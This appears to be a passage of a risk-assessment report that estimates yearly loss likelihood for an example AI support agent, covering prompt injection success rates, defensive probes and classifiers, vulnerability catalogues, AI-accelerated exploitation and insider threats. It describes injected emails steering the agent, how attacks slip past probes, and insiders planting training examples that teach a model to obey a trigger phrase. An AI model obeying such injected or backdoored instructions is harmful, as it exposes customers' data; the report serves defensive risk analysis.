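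The coding results are also harder to interpret because Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content and can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. In the test with the stronger attacker, it answered about 64% of the requests, and 57% of all attempts succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so roughly nine in ten of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 must have worked. The absence of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 is good evidence about those 2,826 requests but weaker evidence about how it would have handled the rest, because the classifiers did not divide the requests at random.

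A customer who pays for Fable 5.1 therefore gets several models, and the content of each request determines which one answers. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the older model took over in about half of the coding runs but in fewer than 10% of the tool-use runs. A company needs to know how often this would happen with its own emails.

Other developers' models did worse on the same benchmark. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% attack success rate after 15 tries, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. PromptArmor describes its own benchmark, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only one known to have broken Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon.

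*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own October figures. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which the attacker types to the model, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material that the model processes. The attack success rate for indirect injections was therefore 2.87%, which isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.1% or 9.26% because the companies used different attacks. OpenAI also describes its larger GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but an assessor can't calculate a yearly likelihood from that comparison.

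How text reaches the model can matter as much as what it contains. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test the company reports. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog article, points out that the improvement applies to web pages and tools, and that resistance got worse for text that staff paste in. If the support agent's software inserts each email into the prompt as though a user had typed it, instead of returning it as a tool result, the weaker result for pasted text may be the relevant one.

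A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September document gives 4.8% for the same model and number of tries, but its results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. An assessor who uses a rate in a risk estimate should also record its date and the version of the test.

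### What zero successes can show

Suppose the company tests the support agent itself. Its testers send 300 injected emails, and the model obeys none of them. The observed rate is zero, but using zero in the yearly calculation would be wrong, because a model with a small true rate will often resist all 300 attempts by chance.

If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

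$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 attempts, the bound is 0.99%, which is the source of the support agent's 1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. The approximation 3/*n* is known as the rule of three. By this rule, the company would need 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1% and the yearly likelihood for the email route from 9.5% to 1%. A single success among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

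The 1% is a cautious upper bound, not a best guess. A common alternative, which the French mathematician Laplace proposed, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives an attack success rate of 1/302, or 0.33%, and a yearly likelihood of 3.3%. Both figures are defensible, but an assessor who uses the upper bound for the model and average estimates for software and insiders will make the model look worse by comparison.

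The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 was based on a test in which attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. In the support agent's setting, a rate that high would produce a loss in about one year in five. In Anthropic's later browser test of 110 scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven scenarios without safeguards and in none with safeguards.

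The bound also depends on how testers arrange their attempts. If the 300 emails were 30 different attacks, each sent ten times, and an attack that fails once always fails, the nine repetitions add nothing and the company has only 30 independent results. The bound then rises to 9.5% and the yearly likelihood to about 61%. Real repetitions add some information, since a language model can respond differently to the same text, but less than new attacks would. For Fable 5.1 with safeguards, the browser test had no successes in 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios. The bound is 0.27% if all the attempts were independent and 2.7% if only the scenarios were.

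Running more attempts doesn't make up for a poor choice of attacks, because the formula treats the test as a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. If the test uses 300 attacks copied from an old list, they are not a random sample of next year's attacks.

### What happens when attackers try again

A success rate per attempt understates the threat from someone who can keep trying. For independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same rule that gave the yearly likelihood for 200 emails. This rule can be checked against published results. The Decoder reported figures at several numbers of tries for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat did so for Claude Opus 4.6. Both are older models. The rows for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's September tests, and their rate per try is an average over all attempts.

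| Model and test | Success rate per try | Tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical desktop | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding with safeguards | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

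Persistence pays in every row, but less than independence would predict, and the gap is widest where attackers had many tries. The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Some are easy to break, others almost impossible, and once an attacker has broken the easy ones, further tries add little. If scenario *i* has its own rate *p*ᵢ, and *p̄* is the average over *m* scenarios, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

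If an attack succeeds half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, its average success rate is 5%. A hundred independent tries at that rate would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success, but the attacker can break only one of the ten scenarios.

This matters for the support agent because the company runs a single deployment, whose risk may differ from the average across forty scenarios. In the coding test with safeguards, all the successful attempts fell in 18 scenarios, where about 4.6% of tries worked. No attempt succeeded in the other 22 scenarios, each of which was tried 200 times. The 2.05% figure averages these two groups, so the company cannot tell from it which group its own application resembles. It can find out only by testing that application with its own instructions and tools.

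The percentages are also less exact than they look because the numbers of scenarios are small. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.6 fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, which equal 11 and 8 out of 14. Anthropic's September desktop test had 14 scenarios, so the improvement may amount to three scenarios.

Attackers' knowledge can link attempts in the same way. The support agent's 9.5% assumes that each injected email has its own separate 1% chance of deceiving the model. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that attackers hold a technique that works 10% of the time, and that otherwise nothing works. The average rate is still 1%. If they have the technique, each email gets past the model and the filter with probability 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, and the chance of at least one loss in the year is

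$$1 - 0.995^{200} = 63.3\%$$

If they don't have it, the chance is zero. The overall yearly likelihood is therefore 0.10 × 63.3%, or 6.3%, instead of 9.5%. The expected number of successful emails is 0.1 a year in both cases, so with the shared technique the losses must fall in fewer years. The chance of two or more successful emails in one year is 2.6% with the shared technique and 0.5% without it.

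A company that cares only about avoiding any incident is better off with the shared technique. An insurer would see it differently because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If an insurer covers 100 companies with identical support agents and the attacks are independent, about ten of them will have a loss in a typical year. With a shared technique, no company has a loss in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year 63 companies claim at once.

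The example also shows how a clean test can mislead. With a 10% success rate, testers who know the technique would almost certainly succeed at least once in 300 attempts, but testers who don't know it will record no successes even in 3,000, whether or not attackers have it. The company should therefore ask its testers how skilled they are and how much they tried to invent new techniques, as well as how many emails they sent.

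Variation between emails changes the yearly likelihood less than a shared secret does. Suppose 190 of the 200 emails are crude copies that never work, and the other ten come from skilled attackers who each succeed 20% of the time, independently. The average is again 1%, and the yearly likelihood is 9.6%, close to the original figure. But nearly all the useful information is then in those ten emails, and a test with crude attacks would miss it.

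### What the rate still lacks

For rare successes, the yearly likelihood of the email route depends on just one product:

$$P \approx 1 - e^{-N a f}$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *a* is the attack success rate, and *f* is the share of successful attacks that get past the safeguards outside the model. A model test measures only *a*. For the support agent, *Naf* = 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1.

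The number of attempts is usually the least certain of the three. With 20 injected emails a year instead of 200, the likelihood is 1%, and with 2,000 it is 63%. A tenfold error in this number distorts the estimate as much as a tenfold error in the success rate, yet developers put great effort into measuring the rate, while few companies can count the attempts. Staff can start with the support agent's logs, but they will mainly find the injections that looked suspicious. The attempts they count must also be comparable to those used to measure the success rate. Each of Shade's 200 tries comes from long training on the target scenario, while an email in the company's inbox may contain something a customer copied from a forum.

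*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn a test score into a probability. It covers attackers who use a model rather than attackers who target one, but the problem is the same. The paper divides a cyberattack on a large company into the same four factors as SaferAI's fuller method, and splits the chance of success into three successive steps. It studies only one of these steps, the creation of working malware.

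In an online workshop, cybersecurity experts looked at five of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench. For each task, they estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed if that were the hardest one its model could solve. The baseline without a model was 25%. The experts' estimates were between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the study left out two who had misread it. Because the experts disagreed widely, getting from a score to a probability took a contested judgement even for one step of one scenario. The rest of the estimate needed evidence that no benchmark contains.

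What an attacker can do with a successful attack depends on the tools the agent can use. Each test scenario has its own simulated tools, and an attack counts as successful if the agent misuses them. The support agent's query tool may be more restricted than the simulated one, so some injections would fail even though the model obeys them. A company that changes its agent's permissions should therefore repeat the test, even if the model hasn't changed.

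The effect of safeguards outside the model is hard to capture in the single term *f*. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat its probes and its action classifier independently, because they act at different points. They do act at different points, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent, and the company's own results for the probes give reason to doubt that they are. With the stronger version of Shade, the probes let through about 20% of the attacks that worked on Opus 5, 23% of those that worked on Fable 5.1, and 81% of those that worked on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.

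Without probes, Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the group, with an attack success rate of 19.47%. With probes, the rate was 15.76%, four times the 3.9% that comes from multiplying 19.47% by the 20% from Opus 5. A safeguard's failure rate on one system therefore can't be applied to another. Perhaps the few attacks subtle enough to deceive Sonnet 5 were also subtle enough to escape the probes.

Safeguards can still make a large difference. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 tries in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. Maloyan found that several layers of defence together cut the success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%. If a published rate already includes such layers, multiplying by their effect again would count them twice. The remaining risk is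 seldom negligible. Anthropic writes that a 1% success rate, the figure in the support agent example, "still represents meaningful risk".

### Scores that multiply success by impact

Some vendors combine the attack success rate with a measure of harm. *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (August 2026) describes a new score from the security company Snyk. Snyk's system attacks each model with methods such as multi-turn persuasion and role-play requests, and other models judge whether each attack worked. The system multiplies the success rate by the impact of the attacker's goal and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better.

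The score has advantages over a label such as "information disclosure". Snyk breaks it down by the attack's goal, such as extracting personal data or generating insecure code, and separates direct from indirect attacks. It also weights impact by type of deployment, so a coding agent and a customer chatbot can get different scores with the same model. The company with the support agent could use these figures to choose between two models by comparing how often each reveals personal data in response to an indirect attack.

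These scores would not show how likely a loss is. Snyk calls the attack success rate "likelihood", but it is the likelihood per attempt, and the score does not include the number of attempts per year. This undermines one argument for multiplication, that it discounts "rare-but-catastrophic" attacks. An attack that works 1% of the time is unlikely to succeed in one attempt, but over 200 attempts with no filter, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If attackers try one goal a thousand times a year and another goal twice, two equal scores can stand for very different yearly losses.

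The account also gives no range of uncertainty. If Snyk tried an attack 30 times on one model and 3,000 times on another and never succeeded, both would score zero, although the upper bounds on the success rate would be about 10% and 0.1%. The multiplication is valid only if the impact values are on a ratio scale rather than ordinal ratings.

Snyk runs every attack against a model with protective instructions in its prompt, and concludes that the score reflects "the attacks that work in production, not just in a lab". Testing with one standard defence is more realistic than testing with none, but it doesn't measure the effect of the support agent's outbound filter, query permissions or reviewers.

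Snyk writes that risk lies in the combination of a model with its tools and skills, and its product lists those tools and skills next to the score. It also reports that, across 3,044 organisations, each model a team knows about comes with roughly 2.8 other AI components that nobody manages, such as libraries and tool servers. The attack success rate stays the same however many of those libraries are out of date.

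## Vulnerability records: known software flaws around the model

The support agent's 4% software likelihood covers break-ins through publicly recorded flaws. To estimate it, the company needs to know which components it runs, which of their recorded flaws an outsider could reach, and how often attackers use such flaws. Public records help with all three, but they describe flaws and attacks worldwide, not the chance of a loss in the company's own application.

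### Where the known flaws are

Some of the most serious flaws are in the tools that developers use to build agents, such as the popular Langflow. Paganini (2025) reports in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* that versions before 1.3.0 had a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, with a CVSS score of 9.8. Anyone who could reach a Langflow server over the network could run their own code on it by sending a specially written web request, without logging in.

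In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. In MITRE's CVE record, *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code*, CISA assesses that exploitation is active, that attackers can automate it and that its technical impact is total. If the support agent ran on such a server, an intruder could probably read the customer database with the agent's password.

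CISA has since listed two more Langflow flaws. The first, CVE-2026-33017, also lets an outsider run code without logging in, according to Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)*. CISA added the second, CVE-2026-9198, in August 2026. It affects versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), so a company that installed version 1.3.0 in 2025 to fix the original Langflow flaw still had this one.

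Model servers have had similar problems, such as the TorchServe flaws in Google's catalogue. Tool connectors are exposed too. For example, the support agent's mail connector handles every email a stranger sends.

Much of the software around a model has nothing to do with AI. CISA's August additions also included a flaw in Apache Tomcat, a common web server. In October 2026 attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-111497, a flaw in Node.js and .NET, two widely used platforms for web applications. Claessens (2026) notes in *Node2Shell* that fixes already existed, so the companies at risk were those that had not installed them. A security review that covered only AI components would miss both flaws.

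Model files carry a different kind of danger because some formats can hide malicious code that runs when software loads the model (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, 2025). One is pickle, a common Python format, and software built on the machine-learning framework PyTorch inherits the risk. Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources. Since pickle is working as documented when it runs such code, a malicious model file may not match any CVE record. Safer formats such as safetensors can't contain executable code.

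### From a component list to reachable flaws

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software and their versions. When CISA announced the August Langflow flaw, a company with an up-to-date list could quickly check whether it ran an affected version. Snyk found that each known model comes with several unmanaged components, which suggests that many companies could not check this quickly.

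An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. Nathanson and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, tested this idea in three pilot studies. In the first, they designed a form with ten categories, from training data to limits on use. Filling it in by hand took too much work to be practical at scale. Many answers relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and a complete form didn't mean that anyone understood the model's security.

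For the second pilot, the team applied the form to the laboratory's internal AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They concluded that a list of ingredients can't show how those ingredients interact to create a vulnerability. They also recommended separate questions for developers, who control the training data, and for deployers, who control the serving software and its patches.

The third pilot produced the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which replaces most of the form with automated checks. The framework's 41 fields include the model's identity, the safety of its file format and the results of running it in isolation. In a demonstration on a compressed version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the software accepted an intact file in a safe format, blocked one in an unsafe format, and rejected one with a single changed byte.

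A probe for contaminated training data produced a much less definite result. In a test with 30 samples, it scored 0.646 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Nathanson and colleagues treat such results as a reason to investigate further rather than as certification.

For the support agent, AIRS could confirm that a model file is the one its publisher released and that loading it won't run hidden code. If the company rents its model from a provider over the internet, it has no file to scan. In either case, the framework doesn't cover tools, connectors or deployment, and Nathanson and colleagues acknowledge that it "under-approximates end-to-end risk". The company would also have to store some of the results separately, because in October 2025 the two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, had no proper place for evidence about unsafe loading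 or for probe results.

A component list usually matches far more flaws than an attacker could use. Suppose the support agent's list matches 60 recorded flaws in the versions the company runs. The agent never uses the code affected by 40 of them, and another 15 are in services that outsiders can't connect to. The likelihood estimate starts from the remaining five, which are reachable and unpatched.

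The company should recheck the 15 whenever the agent changes. If an administrator gave the agent a tool that opens web addresses, an email with injected instructions might make it send a request to an internal service that outsiders can't contact directly. A flaw in that service would become reachable, even though the service and its CVE record hadn't changed.

### What KEV, EPSS and LEV measure

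A flaw's presence in KEV is strong evidence that attackers have used it somewhere, but its absence is much weaker evidence that they haven't. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) explains that CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, matters to systems used by the US government or critical infrastructure, and has some remedy. In December 2024 the catalogue had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs. An exploited flaw in a little-known AI library could fall outside its scope. KEV also doesn't show how many organisations attackers have hit or tried to hit.

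The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, gives every CVE a daily score: the probability that someone will observe it being exploited in the next 30 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* dates the fourth version of EPSS to March 2025. A machine-learning model calculates the scores from several thousand inputs. A small number of security companies supply the training data from sensors on their customers' networks.

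Unlike a CVSS score, an EPSS score is a probability, but it is the probability that someone tries to exploit a flaw. The score can be high even if criminals only try the flaw against thousands of servers that have all been patched, and nobody loses anything. It also covers attempts anywhere in the world, or at least anywhere the sensors cover.

EPSS does not take into account whether attackers have exploited a flaw before. When its maintainers included this information, the model relied on it so heavily that it gave low scores to any flaw without recorded attacks, which made it worse at predicting new attacks. Leaving the information out makes scores too low for flaws that attackers already exploit. The maintainers advise users who have evidence of exploitation to rely on that evidence instead of the score.

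Mell and Spring, from NIST and CISA, propose a third measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). It estimates the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a flaw, using the flaw's past EPSS scores:

$$\text{LEV} \ge 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 - \text{EPSS}_i \times \frac{w_i}{30}\right)$$

Here EPSS*ᵢ* is the score at the start of the *i*-th period and *wᵢ* is the period's length in days, which is 30 for all but possibly the last. The formula applies the rule for combining routes to successive periods. In one of their examples, a flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy never had a listed score above 0.16, but its scores over 20 periods combine to a LEV of 0.70.

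The calculation works even if the periods are not independent, as long as each score is the probability of exploitation given that there has been none so far, which is roughly what EPSS estimates. After a first attack, the true probability of another is higher than the score, so the formula gives a lower bound. But errors repeated in every score add up. If the correct scores for SupportCandy were half the published ones, its LEV would be about 0.44. Mell and Spring say LEV's margin of error is unknown because testing it would require exploitation data that isn't public.

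LEV can't replace KEV either. A list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 would include at most 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. Most flaws have a very low probability of exploitation, but there are so many of them that attackers still exploit a fair number, and LEV can't identify which.

Mell and Spring suggest prioritizing patches by the highest of a flaw's EPSS score, its LEV and, if the flaw is in KEV, a value of 1. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the result isn't a likelihood of loss. Every flaw in KEV would get 100%, even though a company with one such flaw isn't certain to lose its customer records.

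The assessor has to add the missing steps. For each of the support agent's five flaws, suppose there is a 20% chance that attackers exploit it somewhere during the year. A steady EPSS score of about 1.8% would give that figure over twelve months. Suppose there is then a 10% chance that they break into this company's server with it, and a 40% chance that they get from the server to the customer records. The yearly likelihood for one flaw is

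$$0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. For all five, if they are independent, it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^5 = 3.9\%$$

which rounds to the 4% in the example. Whatever the connection between the flaws, the figure must lie between 0.8% and 4.0%, so their independence matters less than the 0.8% itself. Of its three factors, only the first has a public source. The company's own exposure and network design determine the other two, and for these it would need tests of its network or the judgement of experts.

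The calculation also treats the five flaws as open all year. The company will patch some and discover others, so five should be the average number open at any time. A single scan the day after a round of updates would understate the risk.

### Why 1.4% is not one company's risk

The number of newly recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). By VulnCheck's figures, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

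That share depends on which flaws the analysts include. Mell and Spring used LEV to estimate how many CVEs somebody had observed attackers exploiting by January 2025:

| CVEs included | Number | Expected to be exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published since March 2023 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
| Published since February 2022 | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% |
| Published since April 2021 | 112,754 | 9,791 | 8.7% |
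| All | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% |

Attackers have had more time to use the older flaws, so a low share among this year's flaws partly reflects how new they are. The estimates for older flaws are less reliable, because they use earlier versions of EPSS or lack early scores.

The count of exploited flaws also depends on who tracks them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the same surge, and Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives its count as 141 exploited flaws from January to August. That is about 0.2% of the 67,000 CVEs CISA had counted by late September.

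The 1.4% is the share of flaws that someone has exploited at least once. None of these percentages is the chance that a particular company will have a loss. If the support agent's company had 500 recorded flaws across its systems, each with a 1.4% chance of exploitation, attackers would almost certainly have used at least one of them against someone, but that would not make an attack on the company itself almost certain.

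The 1.4% figure can also be far too low. Attackers are already exploiting the Langflow flaw and can automate the attack, so a company with an unpatched Langflow server on the open internet may face many times that chance of a break-in over a year. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that security teams set priorities by exploitation data, exposure and business impact together, and the last two differ between companies.

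Vulnerability records have contained less detail since NVD narrowed its analysis on 15 April 2026. Its staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than the year before, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. At a conference on the day of the change, the NIST scientist Harold Booth said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*).

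NIST moved every unanalysed flaw from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category unless it was in KEV, according to The Hacker News (2026). NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE number had already supplied one. That organisation is often the software's vendor, so many flaws no longer get an independent severity score.

NIST lists severity scores and the names of affected products among the details that NVD adds. A scanner that matches components by these names can therefore miss a flaw that NVD hasn't analysed. The support agent's scan would then show four flaws instead of five, and the estimated likelihood would fall to 3.2% even though the risk was the same.

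### Faster discovery and cheaper attacks

AI is helping people find flaws faster than companies can fix them. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit, but warns of a "critical window of risk" before then. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Microsoft's customers have to test and install the fixes. Mell and Spring cite a 2022 finding that companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month. At that pace, about half of the flaws open today would still be open in four months.

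Attackers can be much quicker. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software, CVE-2026-1731, that an AI agent found on its own. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its publication and five more within a week. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch to find out what the patch fixed. A patch can therefore increase the danger for companies that are slow to install it.

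Still, attackers have used very few of the new flaws. Only one of Microsoft's 1,415 October advisories concerned a flaw that attackers had already exploited. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

Published attack code is a less useful warning sign than it used to be. Peterson (2026) found in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written examples now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public. The most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a code repository is that it contains no attack code.

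The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide to the change in risk than the number recorded. Available counts differ on how fast the number of exploited flaws has grown. The last column of the table shows what the support agent's 3.9% would become if each flaw's 0.8% grew at the same rate.

| Measure of exploited flaws | Growth in 2026 | Software likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to KEV, from Cisco's research unit Talos | 37% | 5.4% |
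| Google's count, as a monthly average | 67% | 6.5% |
| VulnCheck's steady share of a doubled total | About 100% | 7.7% |

These figures are rough because KEV has a limited scope and a worldwide count of exploited flaws doesn't directly measure one company's risk. Talos also expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, at such prices an attacker could afford to target a company that would not have been worth several days of an expert's time.

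KEV and EPSS could easily fail to reflect this change, because both record whether attackers exploit a flaw, not how many companies they attack with it. If criminals used the same flaws against ten times as many targets, KEV would not grow. For the support agent, cheaper attacks would raise the 10% chance that attackers who exploit a flaw break into this company. If that chance doubled to 20%, the software likelihood would be 7.7%, even with no new flaws.

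The evidence on the discovery of flaws is better than the evidence on the cost of attacks, and it supports a moderate increase in the software likelihood for 2026. Cheaper attacks could have a larger effect, but that effect would appear first in companies' own records of attempted break-ins.

### Model weaknesses and CVE numbers

The 100,000 CVEs contain little information about prompt injection. A CVE record normally describes a flaw in particular versions of a product, and a newer version usually fixes it. A company can get a yes-or-no answer about whether it has the flaw. A model's tendency to obey injected instructions is a matter of degree, and if David C is right, training may never bring it to zero. A CVE record for following instructions in emails would apply to nearly every model, and nobody could ever close it. A provider may also update a hosted model without customers being able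 to tell which version they are using.

Such weaknesses could still be worth numbering, because KEV, EPSS and LEV all rely on CVE numbers and so don't count attacks on weaknesses without one. A shared number would also let two companies recognise that the same technique had worked against both of them. But if every successful attack text had its own number, the catalogue would fill with entries that soon meant little.

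The most practical test for giving a flaw a vulnerability record is whether someone can fix the product. EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE number, and Microsoft could change how its product handled the malicious text. A number would also make sense for a bug in a commercial email filter that let disguised addresses through. The support agent's model follows the instructions in 1% of injected emails, which is better recorded as a rate. AIRS already makes this distinction, since its file format check allows or blocks a file, while its fields for backdoors and jailbreaks hold measured results.

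If a prompt injection flaw has a CVE number, an assessor can easily count it twice, because it may appear in the software scan and also raise the attack success rate in a test of the whole application. The company should assign it to only one route.

### What known flaws reveal about unknown ones

The support agent's 4% covers only flaws that were on record when the company ran its scan. Attackers also use zero-days, which Google Threat Intelligence Group defines as flaws maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. The group acknowledges that its count of zero-days may be incomplete. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI developed. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

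A clean scan is weak evidence that software has no serious flaws. The flaw now recorded as CVE-2026-9198 was already in Langflow 1.3.0 in 2025, but no scanner could have matched the software to a record that did not exist yet. A product may have few known flaws because its code is good or because nobody has examined it closely. It may have many because its code is poor, or because researchers have searched it thoroughly and its developers have fixed the flaws researchers found. Now that AI does much of the searching, a sudden rise in a product's CVE count is even harder to interpret.

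An assessor can learn more from a product's history of exploited flaws. CISA listed three Langflow flaws in about 15 months, so a company that uses Langflow should expect further ones. Langflow is an example here because attackers have exploited it repeatedly, so its rate would be too high an estimate for a typical agent framework.

The company can add an allowance for unknown flaws if it labels it as a judgement. An allowance of 1% a year would raise the software likelihood from 3.9% to 4.9% and the total for all three routes from 14.9% to 15.7%. The allowance may need to grow, because the two OpenAI models did original security research to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, where the institute had not deliberately planted a way in.

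The company cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported, but it can limit what an intruder gains from one. In the example, someone who breaks into the server has a 40% chance of reaching customer records. If the company halved that chance by restricting the server's access to the database, the likelihood of an intruder reaching the records through the five known flaws would fall from 3.9% to 2.0%. The risk from unknown flaws in the same server would also halve.

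## Insider cases and surveys: people with access, and AI agents treated as insiders

The support agent's 2% insider likelihood rests on two numbers. Forty people at the invented company can reach customer records as part of their jobs, and the company assumes that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing a loss:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{40} = 1.98\%$$

The company can get the first number from its own access lists. The second is much harder to support, because people have no equivalent of a CVE record or an EPSS score. The evidence is mainly court cases, companies' statements about their own staff, breach datasets and surveys of security managers, some of which come from firms that sell security products.

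### Malicious, careless and impersonated insiders

A malicious insider uses authorised access to do harm or make money. A careless insider causes a loss by mistake, for instance by pasting customer records into a public chatbot. An impersonated insider is an employee whose account an outsider has taken over, often with a stolen password.

Impersonation doesn't strictly fit the definition of an insider, since the outsider has no authorisation. But the customer database receives a valid login either way, and the same permissions limit the damage. The company also has nowhere else to count impersonation, because its 4% software likelihood covers only recorded flaws. So it includes stolen logins in the 1 in 2,000, except where the attacker got the password by exploiting a software flaw.

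The distinction matters most for choosing safeguards. The threat of prosecution may deter a support worker who is thinking of selling the customer list, but it won't stop one who attaches the wrong file by mistake. A second login step stops many people with stolen passwords but barely slows down the account's owner. The company can't use a single figure for all insiders, even a correct one, to work out what any one safeguard is worth.

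### What an insider can do to an AI application

The simplest way for an insider to cause a loss is to copy data. A support worker, for example, can export the customer table without using the AI agent. If the company hosts its own model, an insider can also copy the weights, the numbers that training produced. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. If the company rents its model from a provider, its staff have no weights to copy.

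Other acts steal nothing but make the application easier to attack. An insider could rewrite the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) or plant text in the data the agent looks up. If the company trained its model further on old conversations, someone could add examples that teach the model to obey a particular phrase. The table applies some invented changes to the email route, assuming each lasts a whole year.

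| Insider's change | Effect on the calculation | Yearly likelihood, email route |
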